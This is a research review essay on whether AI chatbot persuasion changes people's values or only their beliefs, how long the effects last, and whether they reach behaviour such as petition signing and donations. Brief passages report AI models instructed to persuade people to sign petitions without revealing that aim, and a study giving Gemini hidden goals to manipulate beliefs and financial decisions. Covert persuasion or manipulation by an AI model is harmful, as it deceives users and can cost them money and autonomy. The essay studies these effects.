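Adults' values are moderately to highly stable, according to the research that Russo and colleagues review. The biggest changes come in adolescence, and smaller ones follow events such as starting university, becoming a parent, migrating or living through a war. People are mostly satisfied with their values and don't try to change them. They also tend to remember events that fit their values and reinterpret those that don't.

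The psychologists Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin named five things that can change values: cues that activate a value, a wish to be consistent, identification with a person or group, adaptation to new surroundings, and persuasion. Sociologists found something close to identification and adaptation in religious converts. Chatbot experiments have mainly tested persuasion and activation.

Survey answers also vary without any lasting change in people's views. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart. It compared two explanations for why people's answers change. One is that people actively update their views in response to new information. The other is that people settle their views early in life,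 and their later answers only fluctuate around them.

Interviewing the same people three times can help distinguish these accounts. Suppose answers correlate at 0.6 from one interview to the next. If people keep each change until the next one, the first and third answers should correlate at only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), because the first affects the third only through the second. If people have settled views, the first and third answers should still correlate at 0.6, because each measures the same underlying view equally well. Kiley and Vaisey found a complicated pattern that fitted settled views somewhat better. Most of the changes looked like temporary fluctuation or measurement error.

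*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) qualifies this conclusion. Studies that follow people for only a few years tend to find stability, while longer ones increasingly find changes after major life events. Neither kind of study shows what happens after a deliberate attempt at persuasion. The people who believed less strongly in a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot had not returned to their old answers two months later.

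In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on many policies and answer questions about them almost at random. If three people in ten held a firm opinion on a policy and the other seven guessed, the correlation between any two interviews would be about 0.3, however far apart they were. The correlations would be the same if everyone had a settled opinion but a badly worded question measured it only weakly. Correlations that stay the same over time are therefore evidence against active updating, but we can't tell from them how many people had an opinion.

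If Converse was right, some of what researchers record as persuasion may be people forming an opinion for the first time, which they can do without changing any of their values. Newly formed opinions may explain why chatbots had such a large effect on people's views of psychedelics in Massachusetts.

### Experiments that moved values without AI

Milton Rokeach developed the best-known method of changing values, *self-confrontation*, decades before chatbots. He told students that their peers ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that this meant their peers cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Students who saw the same order in their own ranking could become dissatisfied with themselves. Rokeach reported that they still ranked equality higher more than a year later.

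Maio and colleagues used a version of this method in 2009 with 175 British students. They showed the students an invented ranking of values, attributed to their peers, with one group of values at the top, and had them read and write about why those values mattered. The students then rated those values as more important and the values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle as less important.

Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments, in 14 articles, that tried to change values as Schwartz defines them. The experimenters generally reported success, with small to medium effects where they gave a size. Their methods included having people think about their own death, remember a parent's support, or watch scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. The scenes made German teenagers care more about the welfare of all people and nature (d = 0.40) and less about conservation values such as security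 and tradition (d = 0.53).

The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from a 30-minute exercise in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014). Students read about the benefits of helping others, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. A control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change. The exercise raised the importance students placed on benevolence, the value of caring for people close to oneself. Russo and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.53 immediately afterwards and d = 0.43 four weeks later.

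We can't calculate retention by dividing the second figure by the first, because Arieli and colleagues measured them in different students. The four-week experiment had about 29 people in each group, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Still, it suggests that half an hour of reading and writing can shift a reported value for a month, with no relationship involved. A conversation with an AI could include all the same exercises.

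The rest of the evidence on lasting change is limited, because only one other article in the review, by Hirose, has a later follow-up. In that experiment, people rated their values higher after imagining how it would feel to live up to them, but three months later the increase remained for only three values. The largest effects in the review come from four people who spent 180 days sealed in a simulated space station, with no comparison group. Most of the other participants were undergraduates. Russo and colleagues also warn that journals often don't publish unsuccessful experiments, which would make values look easier to change than they are.

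Some of this research suggests that some values could be easier to attack than political opinions, although Rokeach expected values to be more firmly rooted than attitudes. Maio and Olson argued that people rarely hear anyone dispute the worth of equality or kindness, so they have few arguments ready to defend it. A person may have often defended her view of abortion without ever having defended her belief in equality. In a later experiment by Bernard, Maio and Olson, students read an essay against equality. Those who had first practised arguing for or against equality then rated it higher than those who had not (d = 0.57).

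### Are participants telling researchers what they want to hear?

Demand effects could explain part of these results. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) measured the size of such effects in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by repeating five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 participants in all. They told a randomly chosen group what the researchers expected to find. If participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the experimental effects should have been larger in this group.

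When Mummolo and Peterson told people the hypothesis being tested, the results stayed much the same. About a third of the people who received no hint could pick the true hypothesis from a list, and telling people what it was raised that share. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many experienced survey-takers work, the bonus raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five. It had no detectable effect on people from a different supplier, who seemed less attentive.

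Mummolo and Peterson also estimated how much, at most, participants' wish to help the researchers could inflate the results of ordinary surveys. People who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of one experiment showed an effect six points larger than other people in the next one, though the difference could be due to chance. If it was real and came entirely from a wish to help, it would inflate the overall result by two to three points, because only 38 per cent of people had guessed correctly. The falls of 12 to 17 points in conspiracy beliefs are much larger than that, but the 2.9-point gap between the audiences of the two American election chatbots is about the same size.

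De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, hinted at the desired answer in 11 standard tasks and estimated the possible distortion at 0.13 standard deviations on average. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies and gives an average of 0.21, with considerable variation. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, open hints made no detectable difference among 2,254 participants. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the problem is limited and that good design usually deals with it.

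An effect of 0.21 would still matter for research on values, since it is about half the size of the value shifts in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But they told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and their control group filled in the same questionnaires, so participants' guesses about the study's purpose are unlikely to explain the result. Such guesses could more plausibly explain part of the kindness exercise's result, because those students had just written an essay praising kindness.

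Demand effects may also be a greater risk in conversations with chatbots than in the surveys that Mummolo and Peterson tested. Psychologists first worried about these effects in laboratories, where participants pick up cues from a researcher in the room. An online survey has no researcher present, but a chatbot that argues politely for one side for ten minutes, responding to everything a person types, may bring back some of the pressure to agree.

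People also like to appear kind and fair, whatever the researchers expect. This *social desirability bias* could raise ratings of benevolence after any conversation that reminds people of others' needs.

Researchers can reduce the pressure by disguising the follow-up. Some weeks after the conversation, participants receive what looks like an unrelated survey from another organization, with the important questions mixed in among others. An experiment on attitudes to Ukraine used such a survey a month after the conversation. The disguise makes it harder for participants to connect the questions with the chatbot, or to repeat an earlier answer just to be consistent. It also misleads them, so researchers need to explain the survey's purpose afterwards.

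### A test with two issues

The nurse's move from −2 to +1 on the carbon tax could reflect a changed belief or a changed value. Asking her about a policy that she and the chatbot never discussed can help distinguish the two.

Suppose her country is also considering a ban on cheap imported meat from farms that treat animals badly. She thinks the ban would probably reduce suffering (belief 0.8, evaluation +3) but might make families like hers poorer by raising food prices (belief 0.6, evaluation −5). Her total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × (−5) = −0.6, so she is slightly against the ban.

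Learning about the carbon tax rebate doesn't change her beliefs about the price of meat, so her total for the ban remains −0.6. But if she now rates the poverty of families like hers at −1.25 instead of −5, the total becomes 2.4 − 0.75 = +1.65.

| | Carbon tax (discussed) | Meat import ban (not discussed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| After a changed belief about the rebate | +1.0 | −0.6 |
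| After a change in how much she minds poverty | +1.0 | +1.65 |

In the model, a change in an evaluation affects support for each policy in proportion to the strength of the belief that connects them. Support for the carbon tax rose by three points with a belief strength of 0.8, so the same change in evaluation should raise support for the ban, with a belief strength of 0.6, by 3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25 points.

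A conversation could also make a participant more agreeable or put her in a good mood, and she might then rate every policy higher. To check for this, researchers can add a policy that the changed value would lead her to rate lower. If she minds poverty less, she should rate free school meals lower, whereas a good mood would raise her rating.

A change in a broad factual belief could still look like a change of values on this test. If the chatbot convinces her that families quickly adjust to higher prices, she may mind higher prices less in both cases while caring about her children's security as much as before. Researchers would have to ask about such beliefs and see whether views on the second issue still change among people whose beliefs stayed the same. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers would not have assigned who kept their beliefs. The test can also miss a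 real change of values if the person made up her mind about the second issue years ago.

Blankenship and colleagues used similar reasoning in a study without AI. They tried to change students' attitudes toward affirmative action by having them read an attack on equality, the value behind it. According to Russo and colleagues, students who read such attacks rated equality less favourably and felt less sure of it. It seems that attacking a value can weaken people's support for it, at least for the length of an experiment.

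### How the AI experiments score

Most experiments with persuasive chatbots asked only about the issue under discussion, so they can't show whether people's values changed. These include the British experiments on 707 political issues and the American one on transgender rights. A few experiments also asked about something else.

| Experiment | Subject of the conversation | What else the researchers measured | Result |
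|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | Legalizing psychedelics | Other drug policies | No detectable change on cannabis; a small rise on synthetic drugs among people without strong views |
| Wise and colleagues | Defence spending | Other public spending | No significant differences, in a small sample |
| Costello and colleagues | One conspiracy theory | Other conspiracy theories | Belief fell |
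| Teng and colleagues | Minor wrongs | Minor wrongs not discussed | No significant change during the conversation |
| Lyu and colleagues, second study | Moral dilemmas | Eleven public policies | Indirect effects on agreement with most, toward opposition |
| Rahman and colleagues | Another person's dilemma | Value priorities at the next dilemma | No detectable difference |

The Massachusetts experiment is the closest to a proper test, and its result suggests that people changed their beliefs rather than their values, though cannabis was an imperfect choice of second issue. The fall in belief in other conspiracy theories shows that the effect extended beyond the subject of the conversation, but a change in a factual assumption could explain this.

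Only Lyu and colleagues report a result that looks like a change in moral outlook that extends to new issues, but a general readiness to say no could also explain it.

The study of value priorities could have compared participants' values with their decisions, because participants wrote advice each time, but the researchers did not score which course of action they recommended. We therefore don't know whether participants who rated success higher were also more likely to tell someone to take the better-paid job in another city.

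Overall, these scores are weak evidence that AI persuasion changed people's beliefs and attitudes rather than their values. None of the researchers set out to pick additional issues that depended on a particular value, so they could easily have missed a change of values.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would measure everyone twice, two weeks apart, before anyone talks to an AI. The two baselines would show how much each person's answers drift without persuasion. They would also reduce regression to the mean, which was a problem in the Hong Kong study of moral verdicts.

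A computer would then assign people to one of three chatbots. The first would give facts about the carbon tax rebate, the second would argue that people worry too much about money, and the third would chat about something unrelated. The second chatbot is included to check the method. If people's answers on the other issues stay the same even after a chatbot argues directly against a value, either the value is hard to change or the questions aren't sensitive enough to detect the change.

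Afterwards, participants would rate the carbon tax, the meat ban and free school meals, and report their beliefs about all three. They would also choose whether to give something up, for example by dividing a real £20 between themselves and a charity for poor families, because it is easier to say that poverty matters than to donate money.

At the start, participants would also name a friend or relative to rate their values. A wife, for example, can rate how much each of Schwartz's portraits is like her husband, just as he can rate himself. She would do this before the conversation and six months later, without knowing which chatbot he had used. She can judge only what he says and does, so she may miss a private change, but she has no reason to please the researchers.

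Participants themselves would receive the disguised survey after six months. They would have to agree at the start to later surveys whose purpose they would learn only at the end.

| Measurement | If only a belief changed | If a value was briefly activated | If a value changed lastingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, same day | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| Meat ban and school meals, same day | Do not move | Move in opposite directions | Move in opposite directions |
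| Gift to charity, same day | Does not change | May change | Changes |
| Meat ban and school meals, after six months | Do not move | Do not move | Still moved |
| Friend's ratings, after six months | No change | No change | Change |

Such an experiment would need to be large, because people's views will shift less on an issue they didn't discuss than on the one they did. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point shift on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 24 requires about 2,260 people in each group if there is no baseline measurement. With one baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the final answer, the number falls to about 1,150, and with the average of two it falls to about 960. To test whether relationships matter, the researchers could add a group that talks with the second chatbot every day for several months.

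## How long the shifts last

Values guide people's choices for years, so if a conversation with an AI changed someone's values, the change should still be there weeks or months later. Researchers test this by contacting participants again and calculating retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains.

Few experiments on AI persuasion have followed people for longer than two months. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed up after five weeks. Their 5,198 American participants talked with Claude about whether illegal immigrants should pay the reduced fees that state colleges charge local students, watched a video of a teacher arguing that they should, or watched an unrelated video. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed opinions on the sale of kidneys for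 18 weeks. The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who in September 2026 contacted the people who had discussed British policies with AI, debaters or canvassers a median of ten months earlier.

### Ten experiments compared

| Experiment | What it measured | Immediate effect | Follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | 0.31 to 0.43 scale points | Next task, same session | None detectable |
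| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth toward transgender people | 4 to 5 points | 1 week | Unclear: from a third to nearly all |
| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on minor wrongs | 0.39 points (leniency), 1.25 (strictness) | 2 weeks | Leniency 0 to 26%, strictness 58 to 83% (estimates) |
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Style of moral reasoning | d = 0.90 and 0.98 | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy attitudes | About 10 points | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
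| Chen and colleagues | Attitudes to immigration policy | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between Harris and Trump | 2.9 points | About 6 weeks | 26%, or 34% by another method |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 12 to 17 points | 2 months | About 100% |
| Sheen | Attitude to legal kidney markets | d = 0.42 | 18 weeks | 31 to 43%, possibly due to chance |
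| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy attitudes | 12.9 points | 10 months (median) | 14% |

The retention figures for moral verdicts need correcting before they can go in such a table. Uncorrected, they exceed 100 per cent because ratings kept moving in the chatbot's direction after the conversation, but part of that movement is regression to the mean. With a test-retest correlation of 0.66, ratings of the acts that the chatbot criticized ended up 0.73 points above the level expected without persuasion, which is 58 per cent of the immediate 1.25-point shift. With a correlation of 0.8, retention is 83 per cent. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the same calculation gives no retention at the lower correlation and about a quarter at the higher one.

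The immediate effect in the 2025 policy experiment is also inferred. Hackenburg and colleagues report that talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than reading a message it had written, which puts the effect of the conversation at about 10 points. The share of the effect that lasted was 36 per cent for the first of two sets of conversations and 42 per cent for the second.

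*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, cites the third of the shift in candidate preference that remained as evidence against critics who thought such shifts too volatile to matter. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when the two groups were compared directly, the remaining difference was only three-quarters of a point, which could be chance.

Shifts in belief in conspiracy theories lasted in full, shifts in attitudes to policies and candidates faded by between two-fifths and six-sevenths, and the one shift in value priorities disappeared within the session. This pattern fits the view that AI changes beliefs but not values. However, the models in the values experiment were told not to persuade anyone, and the follow-ups range from minutes to months.

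### A half-life of three weeks

If an effect shrinks at a constant rate, we can describe it by its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its size:

half-life = days elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ share remaining)

If the shifts decay exponentially, their half-life is about 20 days when 36 per cent remains after 30 days, and about 24 days when 42 per cent remains. The half-life in the American election experiment is similar, at about 21 days, based on 26 per cent remaining after 41 days.

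At that rate, less than a thousandth of the effect would survive ten months. The 2026 follow-up found an effect of 1.9 points (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), which is 14 per cent of the original 12.9. The two sets of experiments used different models, and the later conversations were longer, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The decay probably slows down, perhaps because a small part of the effect stays and the rest fades quickly. If 14 per cent is permanent, the other 86 per cent would need a half-life of 15 to 19 days to leave 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect after a month.

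A single follow-up can't show this pattern. An effect that has fallen to 40 per cent after a month might still be falling towards zero, or it might have dropped to 40 per cent in the first week and stayed there. Distinguishing these requires at least two later measurements of the same people. Even the ten-month figure doesn't show whether the remaining 14 per cent is permanent or still shrinking.

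The AI's effect was still detectable after months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid replies leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions that people have not thought through tend not to last. They argue that such a lasting effect is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is a good argument against a wish to please as the whole explanation, though they did not preregister the follow-up.

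Chen and colleagues found no such difference between messengers. The teacher's video retained 56 per cent of its effect after five weeks and the chatbot 57 per cent. Whether the chatbot had introduced itself as a human or an AI also made no detectable difference.

### Kidney markets and free trade

Sheen, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought that persuasion usually fades because people take it in passively. Sheen expected changes made through conversation to last, because people have to put their own view into words and answer objections. To test this, Sheen chose the policy of letting people buy and sell kidneys, which around 80 per cent of economists and 44 per cent of the public supported in earlier surveys cited in the thesis.

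The first study analysed responses from 632 Americans, who rated legal kidney markets from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Most of them then replied three times to a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for these markets using one of four approaches: utilitarian arguments (the greatest overall good), deontological arguments (moral duty), appeals to emotion, or a story. People in a control group each wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Each task took about four minutes. The researchers asked everyone for a new rating the same day, then after one, seven and eighteen weeks.

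The table shows the average change from the first rating, divided by the spread of the changes. Changes in brackets could be due to chance. Sheen gives no figure for the immediate effect of stories, but the test statistic implies it was 0.52.

| Argument | Same day | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | (0.19) | (0.25) |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | (0.14) | (0.08) |
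| Emotional | 0.23 | (0.17) | (0.18) | (0.07) |
| Story | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | (0.24) |
| None (control) | (0.04) | (0.03) | (0.04) | (0.02) |

Sheen concludes that the style of argument affects how long persuasion lasts, because stories were the only kind of argument with a statistically significant effect after seven weeks. The evidence for this is thin, since the effects at seven weeks were 0.22 for stories and 0.19 for utilitarian arguments, on opposite sides of the significance threshold. A direct test found no difference in how much the groups had changed. By eighteen weeks the two kinds of argument were level, with only 60 to 70 people left in each group.

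In Sheen's results, the relevant comparison is between the people who talked to the chatbot and those who didn't. The difference was significant on the same day (d = 0.42) and after a week (0.26), but not after seven weeks (0.14) or eighteen. Sheen reports 0.13 at eighteen weeks, although the test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.18. These results are consistent with either a lasting effect about a third of the original size or no lasting effect. The claim that a four-minute chat can change attitudes for months is based instead on a comparison over time. When Sheen combined the four groups, their average was still higher after eighteen weeks than at the start (4.27 against 3.95), while the control group had hardly moved.

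A second study compared kidney markets with free trade, on which Sheen expected people to have firmer opinions. The 867 participants either wrote down their own view (the control group) or talked with GPT-4o, which told them why their own party's supporters liked the policy or why the other party's supporters disliked it. Those who talked with GPT-4o became more favourable than the control group (d = 0.36), but a week later the difference had fallen to 0.13 and was no longer significant. There was no later follow-up for free trade. Contrary to Sheen's expectation, opinions on free trade moved as much as opinions on kidney markets, which is weak evidence against the idea that AI mainly changes people's opinions on unfamiliar questions.

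### Corrected facts can fade too

The effect of a correction on factual beliefs can fade within weeks, although the conspiracy results might suggest that it lasts. In 2023 the political scientist Alexander Coppock and his colleagues published eight experiments on fact-checks from the 2020 election season. They reported that 66 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs remained after one week, and 50 per cent after more than two weeks.

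In 2026, *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrected both figures, to 48.9 and 34.3 per cent. The old numbers were left over from an earlier version of the analysis. A separate copying mistake in the code had made the longer-term effect look statistically significant. Once that is fixed, the margin of error around 34.3 per cent runs from below zero to 76 per cent, so the errata withdraw the claim that the effects are detectable after two weeks but keep the one-week finding.

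The average retention of 34.3 per cent also describes the results poorly. The researchers followed six claims for more than two weeks. Five of the corrections worked at first, but only one still had a detectable effect at the end, and that effect was almost as strong as it was initially. That correction concerned a claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their families.

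The errata also raise the reported effect of fact-checks on people's feelings about the politicians and institutions involved, from less than a quarter of a point to 0.8 points. Even with the revised figure, beliefs moved about thirteen times as far as attitudes.

### Why one belief might outlast an attitude

If factual beliefs can fade within weeks, something else must explain why the conspiracy results lasted. One possible explanation is that people forget different things. When the chatbot reminded the nurse about cleaner air around her hospital, her total in the expectancy-value model rose by 1.5. Six weeks later, she may still believe the point about the air but forget to consider it when a pollster calls, so her total falls back by 1.5 even though her values haven't changed.

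Someone who has decided that the government didn't stage a particular attack can remember that conclusion even after forgetting the figures about steel. Sheen's second study offers some support for this. A week later, people who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately they recalled the arguments was unrelated to how much they had changed their minds (−0.01). The effect of fact-checking a crime statistic depends more on memory, because people have to remember the figure itself.

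People also hear more competing arguments about policies and candidates. A voter who warmed to Harris in August kept hearing the case against her until November. The gap between the treatment and control groups can even close without anyone who talked to the chatbot changing their mind again. For example, if the government advertises the carbon tax rebate on television and the control group learns what the nurse learned from the chatbot, its support could rise to match hers. Measured retention would then fall to zero, although she still holds her new opinion. People in the control group of a conspiracy experiment are much less likely to come across a rebuttal of their own version of a theory.

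Dropout can make retention look higher or lower than it is. Suppose a conversation moves everyone by ten points, then half of the participants keep the whole change and the other half lose all of it. True retention is 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of the first half but only 40 per cent of the second half answer the follow-up, the average remaining change among those who answer is 6.7 points, and retention appears to be 67 per cent. About 14 per cent of participants were missing from the follow-up in the conspiracy study, 16 per cent in the election study, 34 per cent in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 45 per cent in the kidney study and more than half in the study on transgender rights. The conspiracy result is the safest of these, because most of the effect would remain even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their old belief.

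The results also depend on whom researchers recruit and whom they compare. The conspiracy experiments included only believers, whose ratings had a lot of room to fall, while policy experiments usually include people with any opinion. If researchers calculate the immediate effect from all participants but the later effect only from those who came back, part of the apparent decay may be a difference between the two groups. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the immediate effect for only the conversations they could follow up.

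These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in many ways. A cleaner test would change a belief and an attitude in the same conversation, then measure both in the same people several times afterwards.

### Repeated conversations

People often use chatbots repeatedly, so how quickly the effect of one conversation fades may not predict the effect of many. There is little evidence on this yet. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, assigned 576 Americans to a spoken conversation about sustainable shopping with one of four animated characters, a typed conversation with a chatbot, or no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, an unnamed woman, and imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Participants could have the same kind of conversation again in a middle session. About two months after the first session,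 the researchers measured participants' attitudes.

Immediately after the first conversation, people who had talked with the whale scored 0.36 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale of environmental attitudes than people who had talked with nobody. After two months the difference was 0.29 points, but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.04 to 0.62, so we can't tell whether the change lasted. Neither the other characters nor the typed chatbot detectably raised these attitudes at either time.

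The whale had a clearer effect on a simulated shopping task, in which participants chose one product from each of four pairs that differed in the amount of packaging. Those who had talked with the whale chose an average of 0.49 more low-packaging products than the control group at first, and 0.66 more two months later. But the whale wasn't detectably more effective than the other characters. A software fault lost most of the records from the middle session, so the study can't separate a lasting effect of the first conversation from the effect of a second one. Only half of the participants returned, and they were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who didn't.

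*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a month of daily conversations with AI. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, the share choosing AI hardly changed. So repeated conversations can create a preference without anyone arguing for it. The researchers took the final measurement on day 28, when the month of use ended, so the study doesn't show whether the preference would last after a month without the chatbot.

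### Persistence and values

A change of values has to last for some time, though it need not be permanent. The shift in value priorities had gone by the next task, so it was not a change in what people care about in general. Some of the Unification Church members who left within two years may have changed their values and later changed them back, but they lived by their new goals for months, in many different situations. No experiment with AI has yet shown anything similar.

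A lasting shift does not prove that a value has changed, because factual beliefs can last too. The most durable effect in these experiments was on what people think happened in the past. People may also give the same answer later because they remember a verdict, which may have happened in the experiment that used the same twenty moral dilemmas at the follow-up. A changed belief can also last because it affects which arguments people hear afterward. Someone who stops following accounts that promote a conspiracy theory will hear fewer arguments for it, so their belief in it may stay low even if the conversation has faded from memory.

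Retention figures are also averages. If 14 per cent of an effect remains after ten months, everyone may have kept a seventh of their shift, or one person in seven may have kept all of it. A few remembered facts could easily explain a small remaining shift in everyone. If a minority kept the whole shift, researchers would have good reason to contact those people again and ask about issues they never discussed with the AI.

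## Whether persuasion reaches behaviour and group identity

If a conversation makes someone care more about animals, it should affect what they buy, sign and donate to, as well as their questionnaire answers. Most experiments on AI persuasion recorded only what people said. Experiments published in 2026 also tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate real money.

### Signing a petition

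*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part in both. A computer assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, for example to end the suffering of mother pigs or to let asylum seekers work. An AI model then talked with them for about seven minutes, with instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition by entering their full name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind it.

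| Outcome | First experiment (8,000 responses) | Second experiment (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organization and not elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organization | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) | Not measured |
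| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for it (maximum 100) | +2.3 | Not measured |

The result for clicks depended heavily on a petition about child poverty, and without that petition it could be due to chance.

People's attitudes changed less than their behaviour. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organization by 0.18. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point rise in signing equals at least 0.39 standard deviations.

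Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs detectably from zero, but with so few points to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. These correlations compare kinds of conversation, not individuals, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

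Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in the second experiment it was the least effective way to get signatures, at 16.2 points. Conversations that people felt had taught them a lot had larger effects on attitudes (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment) but not on signing (−0.15).

The two effects also seem to have occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction political campaigners draw between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters. They had not planned this analysis, but they checked that the pattern wasn't simply due to supporters' attitude ratings having little room to rise.

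### How people can act differently and care about the same things

The expectancy-value model can explain why a supporter might sign only after a conversation, because her attitude toward signing is separate from her attitude toward the cause. Suppose the nurse wants farmers to treat pigs better and rates that outcome at +4. She thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that her signature will help, and a 0.9 chance that it will fill her inbox with appeals, which she rates at −1. Her total for signing is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so she doesn't sign. If the chatbot persuades her that such petitions often work, raising the first probability to 0.4, the total becomes 1.6 − 0.9 = +0.7. She then signs, even though she cares about pigs no more than before.

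The second experiment tested this kind of argument, along with several that don't depend on new information:

- *A concrete plan.* The AI helped people decide when, where and how they would act. Signing rose by 21.2 points.
- *Small commitments.* The AI first got people to agree with a general value, then to say they intended to act, and then to promise it. Signing rose by 20.6 points.
- *Vivid examples.* The AI described suffering or injustice in detail and asked people to imagine being in that position. This can bring an existing concern to mind at the moment of decision.
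- *Regret.* The AI asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.

An AI that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points, but no strategy was far behind. A direct request from the AI may therefore have mattered more than the strategy it used. Both groups saw the same invitation to sign at the end, but only one had just spent seven minutes discussing the cause with an AI trying to persuade them to sign.

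Some participants who signed may also have come to care more about the cause. The experiments didn't measure values, so we can't tell from signatures alone how many did.

### Giving money away

The other major test of behaviour is the last of four experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. The four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, which measured attitudes, ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 14. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

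In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked with one of eighteen professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Others talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

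People gave 21.3p more than a control group after talking to the AI, and 6.6p more after talking to a fundraiser. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although the fundraisers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

If the conversation had made people more generous in general, or made them care more about children in need, some of the effect should have lasted. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect. This is the most direct evidence that behaviour can change a lot without a lasting change in values, although the control group was small, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

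Behaviour can also change because a person has been misled. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and some measured whether participants committed real money. The model could change beliefs and behaviour. A person who puts money into a bad investment after such a conversation may value financial security as much as before but be mistaken about how to get it.

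### Talking to the other side

A choice with real consequences is usually better evidence of what people want than a click. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,069 American Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes with a chatbot that either played a typical member of the other party discussing immigration or debated cats and dogs. They then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death, and had to do what they chose.

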